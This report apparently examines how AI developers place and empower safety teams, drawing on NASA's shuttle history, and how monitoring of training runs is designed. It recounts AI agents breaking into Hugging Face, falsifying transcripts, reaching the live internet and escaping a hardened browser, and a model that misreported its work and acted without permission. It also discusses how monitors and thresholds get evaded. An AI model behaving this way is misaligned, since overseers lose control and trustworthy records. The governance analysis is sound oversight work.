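OpenAI has tried versions of all three. In July 2023 it created the Superalignment team, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 listed Superalignment alongside two other teams. Safety Systems dealt with the misuse of current models, and Preparedness assessed catastrophic risks from the most advanced models under development.

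OpenAI's Superalignment team was separate on the organisation chart but depended on the company for computing power. Leike resigned in May 2024, complaining that his team had struggled to get enough of it and that safety had taken second place to products. The press reported at the time that the team never received the computing power it was promised. OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Leike's account is one side of a dispute, but a team gains little from having its own name and leader if it cannot run its experiments.

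Gizmodo lists the changes that followed. Miles Brundage, who led work on "AGI readiness", left in October 2024, and OpenAI spread his team across other departments. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can.) OpenAI formed Mission Alignment under Joshua Achiam in September 2024 and closed it in February 2026. Gizmodo treats it as the apparent successor to Superalignment, but OpenAI created it largely to help employees and the public understand the company's mission, so closing it probably removed less technical oversight than the name suggests. Achiam became chief futurist and resigned in July 2026.

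That same month OpenAI merged safety into research. Stan, citing Wired, writes that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new role of vice president of research and safety. Heidecke was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Stan counts this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave two reasons for the reorganisation. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* quotes him as saying that safety work should be part of developing frontier models, with "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. According to Gizmodo, he also told Wired that safety was harder to coordinate than ever because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them sooner.

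The first reason is a good one, because evaluators who receive a finished model two weeks before release can approve or delay it but can no longer change how the researchers trained it. The second supports either merging the teams or keeping them separate, because a company that releases models faster has more decisions to coordinate and also more that someone without a stake in the launch should review. Chen's statements also don't cover what happens when Glaese's two responsibilities conflict. Gizmodo concedes that there is no direct evidence that OpenAI merged the teams to cut safety procedures.

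The Hugging Face break-in cannot be used to judge the merger, because the agents were running on systems that OpenAI had built under the old structure. Wired described the reorganisation on 10 July, and OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Dent (2026) relayed the report in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, a day before OpenAI's denial appeared. OpenAI gave the same denial to at least two outlets. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), a spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

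In an update to *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) notes that nobody disputes the main arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams are responsible for subjects such as biology and cyber. The two sides disagree about whether this amounts to disbanding the team. Constantin had originally written that nobody appeared to have lost a job and that no single team now had a view of every subject. OpenAI's reply only partly answers the second point. Jain may well have that view, but neither account mentions anyone whose job is to look for dangers that span several subjects. If she still reports to Glaese, the only person with a view of every subject also works inside the research organisation.

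Frequent reorganisation causes problems whatever the final structure. When the people who granted an exception leave, their successors may not know why they granted it or what would justify withdrawing it. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the departures of Heidecke, Achiam, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. David Robinson followed in the autumn. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he had led the safety reports for 12 launches and argued in The Atlantic that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its practices. Robinson blames the culture more than any missing rule, and if he is right, changing the reporting lines again would not be enough.

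### Google and Anthropic

In April 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", a reason much like Chen's. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that Google later planned to move a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind in early September 2026. The two moves may not have involved the same people.

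The 90 staff test models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and study how chatbots affect their users. Their new department, global affairs, handles lobbying and public policy. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, members of the team feared losing access to the work of Gemini's developers and, with it, the ability to ask the right research questions. Some asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. Google denied that the move would affect its safety programmes and said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would make them better able to inform the safety of its models.

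The move appears to make the team more independent, since it no longer works for the people who build Gemini, but its new department has interests of its own. That department negotiates with governments, so it has reasons to care how a finding about biological weapons will come across, and it is further from the models. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, reports that Helen King, a senior Google DeepMind executive for responsibility, gave staff assurances about access, computing power, headcount and publishing. The team could check the assurance about access by recording the date on which it first received access to each new version of Gemini and comparing the dates before and after September.

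Google has also kept some safety work close to model development. Two researchers who left DeepMind in 2026, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, had worked on AGI safety there, according to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’*. This arrangement is closer to split responsibilities than to a fully separate team, with one group near model development and another near the policy staff.

Anthropic's own documents also describe a mixture. Its research pages list teams for alignment and for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, while a Safeguards team deals with misuse. In March 2026 the company announced the Anthropic Institute, led by co-founder Jack Clark. The institute includes the Frontier Red Team, which probes models for dangerous abilities, and the teams that study AI's effects on society and the economy. As with Google's transfer, some of the people who test models now work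 in a body that also addresses the public.

Anthropic also has a team inside its research organisation, Alignment Stress-Testing, that looks for ways the company's alignment methods and evaluations could fail. Anthropic introduced the team in January 2024. The team and METR both reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. The team's members understood the methods well, but they belonged to the same research organisation as the people whose work they reviewed.

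In October 2024 Anthropic named Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer, as the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees how the company carries out its policy on severe risks. He understands the models well, but in Schuett's terms he both leads the builders and challenges them. Anthropic's public documents describe what its teams do in much more detail than who sets their budgets or decides their promotions, so an outsider can't easily judge how independent those teams are.

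### What NASA learned about dependent safety staff

No AI developer has published figures showing whether safety staff catch more dangers in one placement than in another. NASA has a longer record, because two public inquiries, 17 years apart, examined where its safety staff were placed in the organisation.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers.

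The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident, titled one chapter of its 1986 report "The Silent Safety Program". Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference held the evening before the launch. After many hours of testimony, the commissioners were surprised to realise that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. The safety offices at Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center worked under the organisations whose work they checked. Of the chief engineer's 20 staff at headquarters, one spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth on its flight safety. The commission recommended a safety office that reported directly to the head of NASA and had authority across the agency, and NASA created an office the same year.

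On 1 February 2003 Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, and another crew of seven died. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the request. Safety staff attended the meetings this time, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they went along with the analysis instead of questioning it.

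The board also found that NASA's reform had fallen short of what the Rogers Commission intended. The new head of safety lacked direct authority over safety staff across the agency, and those staff still depended on the programmes and centres for funding, so the shuttle programme was in effect paying for its own supervision. An AI developer could easily repeat this mistake by appointing a chief safety officer who reports to the company's board while the head of research still funds the evaluators.

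Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) suggests that independence may not be enough. It traces the normalisation of deviance through years of flight reviews. The shuttle's design called for no erosion of the O-rings, but one came back eroded from the second flight, in November 1981. Engineers calculated that the seal still had a margin of safety and recorded the erosion as an acceptable risk. When O-rings from later flights showed worse damage, they repeated the analysis and accepted that too. Each safe return seemed to confirm the last decision, and they judged the next case against the damage they had already accepted.

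In Vaughan's account, managers and engineers followed the review procedures and documented their reasoning, and nobody had to hide evidence for this to happen. An independent safety officer who read the same documents might well have agreed with them. The same drift could affect how the coding model is monitored. The monitor flags an attempt to read another team's files, the attempt proves harmless, and an engineer adds an exception. After a dozen such exceptions, the monitor ignores most attempts to read other teams' files, though nobody decided that it should. To notice this, someone has to compare today's exceptions with the original rule instead of with last month's exceptions.

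"Autonomy, Interdependence, and Social Control" (Vaughan, 1990) examined the bodies that were supposed to supervise shuttle safety. NASA's internal safety units depended on the agency for resources. An outside advisory panel had more freedom, but its members were too far from the daily work to learn what they needed. AI developers face nearly the same choice between a merged and a separate safety team.

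The Columbia board's main remedy was an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. It would control the technical requirements and decide every request to waive them. This addresses the drift Vaughan described, because a project that wanted an exception would have to persuade someone who gained nothing from granting it. The board pointed to the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which began after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. The Navy has not lost a submarine certified under SUBSAFE. The comparison is encouraging, but the Navy works with a familiar technology and can keep a vessel in port until it passes inspection, while an AI developer's product changes every few months.

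NASA set up the authority in 2004 and 2005. Its chief engineer appointed senior engineers, called technical warrant holders, to control the standards in their fields. In 2006, under a new administrator, NASA replaced this arrangement with a system that runs through the directors of its field centres to engineers who work alongside each project. This moved the staff closer to the work, but NASA's rules still require them to have funding separate from the project's, and they can take a disagreement to higher levels.

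The shuttle flew 22 more missions after Columbia without losing a crew, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights. At that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights would still have been (1 − 2/113)²², or about 67 per cent.

NASA's record supports a narrower conclusion. Safety staff who depend on a programme for money tend to stop raising concerns within it, and an office at headquarters changes little if the programmes still provide the money. A developer can follow Chen's argument for early involvement without giving the head of research control of the safety budget.

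### Signs that a placement is failing

Records of money, staff and dates may reveal these problems, most of which won't show on the organisation chart. Someone judging a developer could start with the budget, asking who can take computing power away from the evaluators mid-quarter and what happened the last time a safety test and a product launch needed the same machines. OpenAI publicly promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had as of 2023, but by Leike's account the team still ran short. A promised share therefore matters less than a log of what the team requested and received. If the head of research approves each request, the safety staff are dependent in the same way as NASA's.

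A protected budget gives a head of safety little independence if a research executive can move her best evaluator to a product team. Google's refusal to let worried staff stay in DeepMind shows how little say such people may have in a transfer, even when they believe it will damage their work. Reassignment is less extreme than dismissal, which OpenAI used against three safety employees in October, but it attracts less attention and can have the same effect on a project. A reviewer could check what jobs the last five people who delayed a launch hold now. A developer could also require someone outside research to approve any transfer of safety staff during an evaluation.

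The date safety staff first hear of a launch is easier to measure, and few people would think to falsify it. Suppose the company sets the coding model's release for 2 November and tells the evaluators on 20 October. If their tests take three weeks, they will finish on 10 November, eight days after customers receive the model. The evaluators must then drop tests or ask for a delay that everyone else will resent. Boards can also learn of a launch late. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, claimed that Sam Altman, the chief executive, did not inform the board about the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 (Fortune, 2024).

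This measure would also be a fair test of OpenAI's merger. Chen promised safety staff an earlier role, so they should now hear of launches sooner than they did before July 2026. If they don't, OpenAI has given up some of their independence without giving them the earlier role.

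## Giving the safety function power to stop work

The head of safety agrees with her evaluators that the coding model's release, planned for 2 November, should wait until they finish testing on 10 November. Her options depend on the powers the company gave her before anyone had a launch date to defend.

### Advice, delay, veto and appeal

If the head of safety can only advise, she can send the chief executive a memo saying that the tests are unfinished, and he may launch anyway. He can no longer claim that nobody told him, but he faces no consequences for ignoring her unless someone else reads the memo later.

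If she has the power to delay, she can hold the launch for a fixed period, say 14 days, without anyone's approval. The evaluators finish their tests, and the chief executive decides after seeing the results. Suppose the eight extra days cost the company $4 million. If the tests might find a fault that would do $1 billion of damage, and engineers could repair it before launch, the delay is worth the cost when the chance of finding such a fault is above 1 in 250. She could use this power several times a year without causing a crisis. But if management has already decided to launch, it can wait for the period to end and then go ahead.

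A veto has no end date, so the company cannot release a model until the head of safety agrees. Her colleagues may blame her for the delay, and the company can replace her if it dislikes her decisions. A veto therefore does little to restrain an executive who controls her job. She may also use it only for the most serious dangers and let smaller ones pass.

A right of appeal lets the head of safety take a dispute past the chief executive to the board. She also needs the power to delay a launch, because directors who meet on 15 November cannot prevent a launch on 2 November. A developer that is unwilling to give her a veto could let her delay any launch until a board committee has heard her, which would leave the final decision with the directors.

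During a training run, there may be no time to find an executive. OpenAI's 30-minute rule still relies on staff to pause the run. In September 2026 the company proposed that a run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Staff also need the technical means to stop a run. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists Control Room, a tool the company introduced in November to track and stop AI workloads.

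### Who holds the powers at three developers

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group reads the test results and can recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stricter conditions. Management appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses the chair. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. But the framework gives dissenting members of the group no right to take a case to that committee, so the directors may not learn that anyone disagreed.

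In its November 2026 account of how it manages risk, OpenAI wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the group. This is looser than the 2025 rule, which has the group review every deployment the framework covers. The newer wording also applies to training and internal use, which may explain the difference.

In the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to keep a Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the final decision with the chief executive on whether a model's safeguards were adequate. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and last updated it in May (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which include its reasons for continuing to develop and deploy its models. They cover overall risk and marginal risk, the danger a model adds to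 what other companies' models already pose. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because the marginal risk is small, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve.

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body, to balance the public interest against that of its shareholders. A 2023 forum post, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who would elect a majority of its board within four years. One commenter argued that the board could already dismiss the chief executive for the public good because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check in practice.

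At Google DeepMind, internal councils decide how to respond once a model reaches an alert threshold, a test result that suggests a dangerous ability is near. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes the rule, which says that bodies "such as" the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" Google's Trust & Compliance Council review and approve the response plan. This is close to a veto, because a council that must approve a plan can also block it, but the rule doesn't specify which council has to agree.

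| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a person he designates | The board, whose Safety and Security Committee reviews decisions | Test results and its reasons for major releases, sometimes with redactions |
| Anthropic | Staff who assess the model's risks | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 policy); board and Trust must also approve if the decision rests partly on marginal risk (2026 policy) | The board, to which the Trust elects members | Risk Reports, with its reasons for proceeding |
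| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the response plan | One or more internal councils | Not specified | Safety framework reports on some models, such as Gemini 3 Pro |

### Thresholds

A company can settle part of the argument by choosing a measure, a level and a consequence before anyone knows which model will reach that level. In December 2025, METR found that of twelve developers with published policies, nine had set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI had set conditions only for halting deployment, so under their policies they could stop a release and still go on building the model.

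OpenAI's framework has two levels for each danger it tracks. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical level it needs them during development too, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Because the safeguards only have to be specified, the halt could end before they are built.

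The choice of which harms to count matters as much as the level. The Preparedness Framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties, covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. An attack that killed 200 people would therefore fall under only the Frontier Governance Framework.

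Someone can also avoid triggering a threshold by changing what counts towards it. Suppose the company had promised to suspend internal use of the coding model if it overstepped its permissions more than 30 times in 10,000 tasks. If September's wider permissions cut the count from 50 to 25, the company would no longer have to suspend use. Whoever is responsible for the threshold therefore needs a say in the definitions it depends on.

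InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed limits for every developer on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Each time a company's models were about to pass a set level, it would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI would base the levels on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, and a limit depends on the developer's honesty if no one else can measure its model.

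### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. AI developers borrowed the idea from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes safety cases as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

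A safety case for using the coding model internally might claim that the model cannot send the company's code to an outside server without someone stopping it. That claim would depend on three smaller ones: the network blocks outside connections, the monitor notices attempts to get around the block, and staff respond before much code has left. Each needs its own evidence, such as the results of a week of attempted break-outs, the monitor's detection rate on planted cases, and past response times. A reviewer who rejects one piece of evidence can see which part of the argument depends on it.

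In practice, requiring a safety case differs from setting a threshold mainly when evidence is missing. On 2 November the coding model has not failed any test, because the evaluators have not finished. The company can go ahead under a rule that halts the launch only if the model crosses a threshold, but has to wait until 10 November if the launch requires a complete safety case.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL training run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants would be hard.

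Under the proposal, several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run. IT之家 lists the head of research or a research vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Two of the three lead research, but they could not outvote the head of safety. This veto would give the head of safety much more power than the Safety Advisory Group has under the 2025 framework. The reporting line is a weakness, however, since OpenAI's interim head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, was to work under a research executive.

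OpenAI also wants the managers in charge of a run to answer for its safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews. This would give them a personal reason to want good safeguards, but it might also give them a reason to describe an incident as something less serious.

The Indian Express points out that the guidelines cover RL training but not internal use or public release. By November, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal deployment, or from internal deployment to release.

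### The argument for discretion

The people who write a threshold know less about the danger than those who later apply it. A test may turn out to be much easier than the task it represents, and a model may do well on every test the company thought of and still behave badly. OpenAI's framework allows for this by treating test scores as evidence, but not as conclusive, when deciding whether a model has reached a level.

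Anthropic's objection concerns competitors. Its first policy, from 2023, implicitly required the company to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to keep them safe, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*. By 2025 the policy also allowed interim measures when the required safeguards were not ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, from February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

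Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful ones lose the chance to study the most capable models. It also doubted that any single developer could put in place the strongest protections that future models may need.

This argument is serious when the nearest competitor is close behind and careless. However, several developers can each believe that they are the careful one, and in a close race none has the lead that would make it stop. Judging models by their marginal risk creates the same problem. Suppose existing models create a 3 per cent chance of a serious AI-assisted attack next year, and each new model adds 0.2 percentage points. Every developer can truthfully call its contribution small, but if ten developers each release a model, the chance rises to about 5 per cent.

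OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic requires approval from its board and the Trust. Both rules make it harder to use a competitor's conduct as an excuse, but outsiders can check OpenAI's more easily because the company has to announce the change.

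### GPT-6 Astra, 7 August to 3 September 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a model called Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, and this was the first time it had applied its Critical level. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent.

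Work that met the rules continued, although the framework calls for a halt until OpenAI has specified its Critical safeguards. The company may have regarded its new controls as that specification, or thought that "cannot rule out" was not enough to trigger the halt, but it did not say which. In its May governance framework, however, it had written that it sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.

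On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported that a significant number of research workloads were still paused. The company also promised to revise its Preparedness Framework, which in 2025 it had expected to do before any of its models reached the Critical level.

On 28 August OpenAI restarted a large RL run for future versions of Astra. On 1 September it published *Path to Astra* (2026), which designated Astra as Critical. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen this material before, so it built another test from 20 recent flaws. During that test, Astra used two previously unknown flaws. In work led by experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

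In the same post, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. Part of the evidence was that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals were only one layer of protection, and OpenAI planned to restrict the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. But OpenAI's framework calls for a threshold of effectiveness for each safeguard, and the post gives none for refusals, so readers can't tell whether 91.5 per cent met a standard set beforehand.

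OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). That was 27 days after the first warning and two days after the designation, so outsiders had little time to question the safeguards before customers began using the model.

Under its own rules, the Safety Advisory Group should have made a recommendation on the release, and the chief executive or his delegate should have made the decision. The posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September mention neither step, only what "we" concluded, so readers can't tell whether the group favoured the release, wanted it delayed or gave any advice at all.

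### Who stopped the work

OpenAI stopped work in 2026, which is evidence that a developer can stop even when it loses a lot by doing so. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI's safety function had the power to make the company stop.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety.

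OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" and also pointed to the finding about Astra. The dates suggest that the break-in mattered more to the pause. OpenAI's wording implies that the two-week pause had ended by 18 August. If so, it began by 4 August, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. That conclusion may have prolonged other restrictions, but it probably didn't start this pause. OpenAI's management announced the decision after a public failure. Its posts do not show whether safety staff had demanded a pause or management would have ordered one if the break-in had stayed secret.

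The safety function's role was clearer in September, when a model in training used a misconfigured network service to reach the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The company later paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. IT之家 linked that wider pause to growing reports that agents had gained access to sensitive areas, so outside attention may also have contributed. The safety function found the problem, but the public accounts do not identify who ordered the pause.

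The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence of the safety function's influence. OpenAI abandoned the release after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Jain said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said the decision was separate from the September pause.

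OpenAI's framework sets no threshold for dishonesty. It does list alignment among the safeguards that could show a powerful model is safe, so the test results would have weakened the case for release. But the published explanations rely on judgement about the model's conduct rather than on a threshold it had crossed, which is a point in favour of discretion.

The model was also relatively easy to give up. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI hoped to train new models from the same base. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. That may be true, but it makes the case less informative about what happens when customers badly want a dangerous model. These accounts also don't show whether Jain could have blocked the release if Altman had wanted to go ahead.

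Developers sometimes pause for reasons other than safety. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, and InfoCom, relaying TechCrunch, reports that the company described the delay as independent of any safety incidents. OpenAI said that it had lost ground to competitors during its own pause, and that it had not known whether they applied comparable standards. Anthropic had argued that a promise to pause makes little sense in that situation. OpenAI paused anyway, though a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended halt.

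A company could make a work stoppage easier to judge by recording who first asked for it, who agreed, who objected and who allowed work to resume. It could publish the names of the bodies involved without revealing the technical details.

### Duties to assign responsibility

Some of these arrangements are no longer left entirely to the developer. Commitment 8 of the EU's code of practice requires signatories to define responsibility for severe risks at every level of the company, including who oversees the risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who checks that it is adequate. Signatories must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, which Jan Leike complained his team at OpenAI had lacked. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is legally binding.

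OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible for complying with the code, and its directors oversee severe risks for EU purposes. They could presumably object to offering a model in Europe, but it is harder to see how they would stop a training run in the United States.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, as quoted by METR, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also describe the internal governance practices that ensure they carry it out. The law doesn't require them to give anyone a veto. It holds developers to their own frameworks, so a company whose framework gives safety staff only the right to advise can comply by listening to them.

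The contents of that framework therefore matter a great deal. OpenAI's framework for California is the Frontier Governance Framework, whose highest cyber tier matches the Critical level almost word for word. But OpenAI's promise to halt development at that level appears only in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) calls this older document the foundation of its approach and says it includes practices that go beyond the law. The governance framework refers readers to it for details of how the company decides on deployment, but a court might not find that this reference makes the promise to halt enforceable.

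The White House Accord on Super Intelligence adds a pledge to these duties. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI already had a Safety and Security Committee when it signed, so the pledge will change little there unless that committee starts to hear directly from the safety staff whose advice management has rejected.

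## Monitoring models during training and internal use

Whoever has the power to stop a run needs to know when it has gone wrong. Monitoring has seven steps. The developer lists every place where its models run, decides what to log there, flags suspicious runs, reviews the flags, escalates the serious ones, contains the damage and notifies anyone affected. Each step takes time or money, and each has a gap that developers tend to discover only after an incident.

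### Listing the runs and keeping the logs

The first task is to make sure monitoring covers every run, because it can't flag problems in runs that nobody logs. At the hypothetical developer, the head of safety would probably start with the work the coding model does for engineers. Her list should also include training runs, capability tests, old versions that a researcher has kept for comparison, and copies on people's own machines. She can require every run to go through one monitored platform, or let teams run models where they like and ask them to register. A single platform slows down researchers with unusual needs, so they ask for exceptions, which leave some runs unmonitored.

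A developer can monitor nearly all of one kind of activity and still leave other kinds unmonitored. According to AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*, less than 0.1 per cent of the activity of OpenAI's internal coding agents went unmonitored, mostly in custom or local set-ups. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company also monitored the chain of thought in many of its most advanced training runs, but not in the evaluations from which its agents attacked Hugging Face. A developer should therefore calculate coverage as a share of all its runs and name the kinds of run it does not monitor.

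An incomplete list also makes it harder to shut a model down. After the break-in, OpenAI tried to stop all use of the family of research models mainly responsible. Staff reported by 23 July that they had done so, but according to OpenAI's technical report, they later found another version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July.

The log of each run should at least record the model version, who started the run, the model's chain of thought, and its actions. If twenty agents share one login, an investigator may not be able to tell which of them opened a file. Full logs are expensive to store. They may also contain passwords and colleagues' messages, so the developer has to restrict who can read them.

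Monitoring usually falls short because the record is incomplete or the model has altered it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the Hugging Face attack for the research groups METR and Redwood Research. They estimated that their data covered a bit over 90 per cent of the relevant agent activity, and that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The falsifications they found were small tests and easy to spot. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that it observed attempts to falsify a record of actions, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may refer to different records, but a developer that relies on transcripts needs to know which ones a model can change.

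Keeping logs, even ones that no monitor reads at the time, lets a company later find misconduct it would otherwise miss, though the search can be expensive. OpenAI has gone back through old runs to look for misconduct it missed. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that this review covers around 50 petabytes of data, uses about 7,000 dedicated processors and costs more than $500,000 a day.

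### Flagging and reviewing

A monitor that flags more runs catches more misconduct but also gives reviewers more harmless runs to read. Suppose the developer's models complete 1,000,000 runs in a week, and 10 of them involve serious misconduct. The monitor catches 90 per cent of the serious runs and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. Reviewers then receive:

10 × 0.9 = 9 real cases

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

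The monitor wrongly flags only 1 in 1,000 harmless runs, but fewer than 1 in 100 of the runs it flags are harmful. At ten minutes each, reviewing the roughly 1,000 flags takes 168 hours, or about a week's work for four people. The usual weakness in this review is that someone who has just dismissed a hundred flags in a row may dismiss the next one too quickly.

The developer could have a second, slower program examine each flag before a person does. Suppose it passes on 90 per cent of the real cases it receives and 5 per cent of the false alarms. Reviewers would then get about 8 real cases and 50 false alarms, which they could read in under ten hours. But the second stage discards a real case and cannot recover the one the first stage missed, so the overall detection rate falls from 90 to 81 per cent.

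Developers can make better use of the second stage by making the first one more sensitive. If the first stage catches 98 per cent of serious runs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, the two stages together catch almost as many serious runs as the original monitor did alone, and they require half as much reading.

| Design | Real cases reaching reviewers | False alarms reaching reviewers | Reading time |
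|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 9 of 10 | 1,000 | 168 hours |
| Same first stage, plus a second | 8.1 of 10 | 50 | 10 hours |
| More sensitive first stage, plus a second | 8.8 of 10 | 500 | 85 hours |

These figures assume that the second program is good at judging the runs the first one flags. Those runs are the most confusing, so a program that does well on ordinary runs may do much worse on them.

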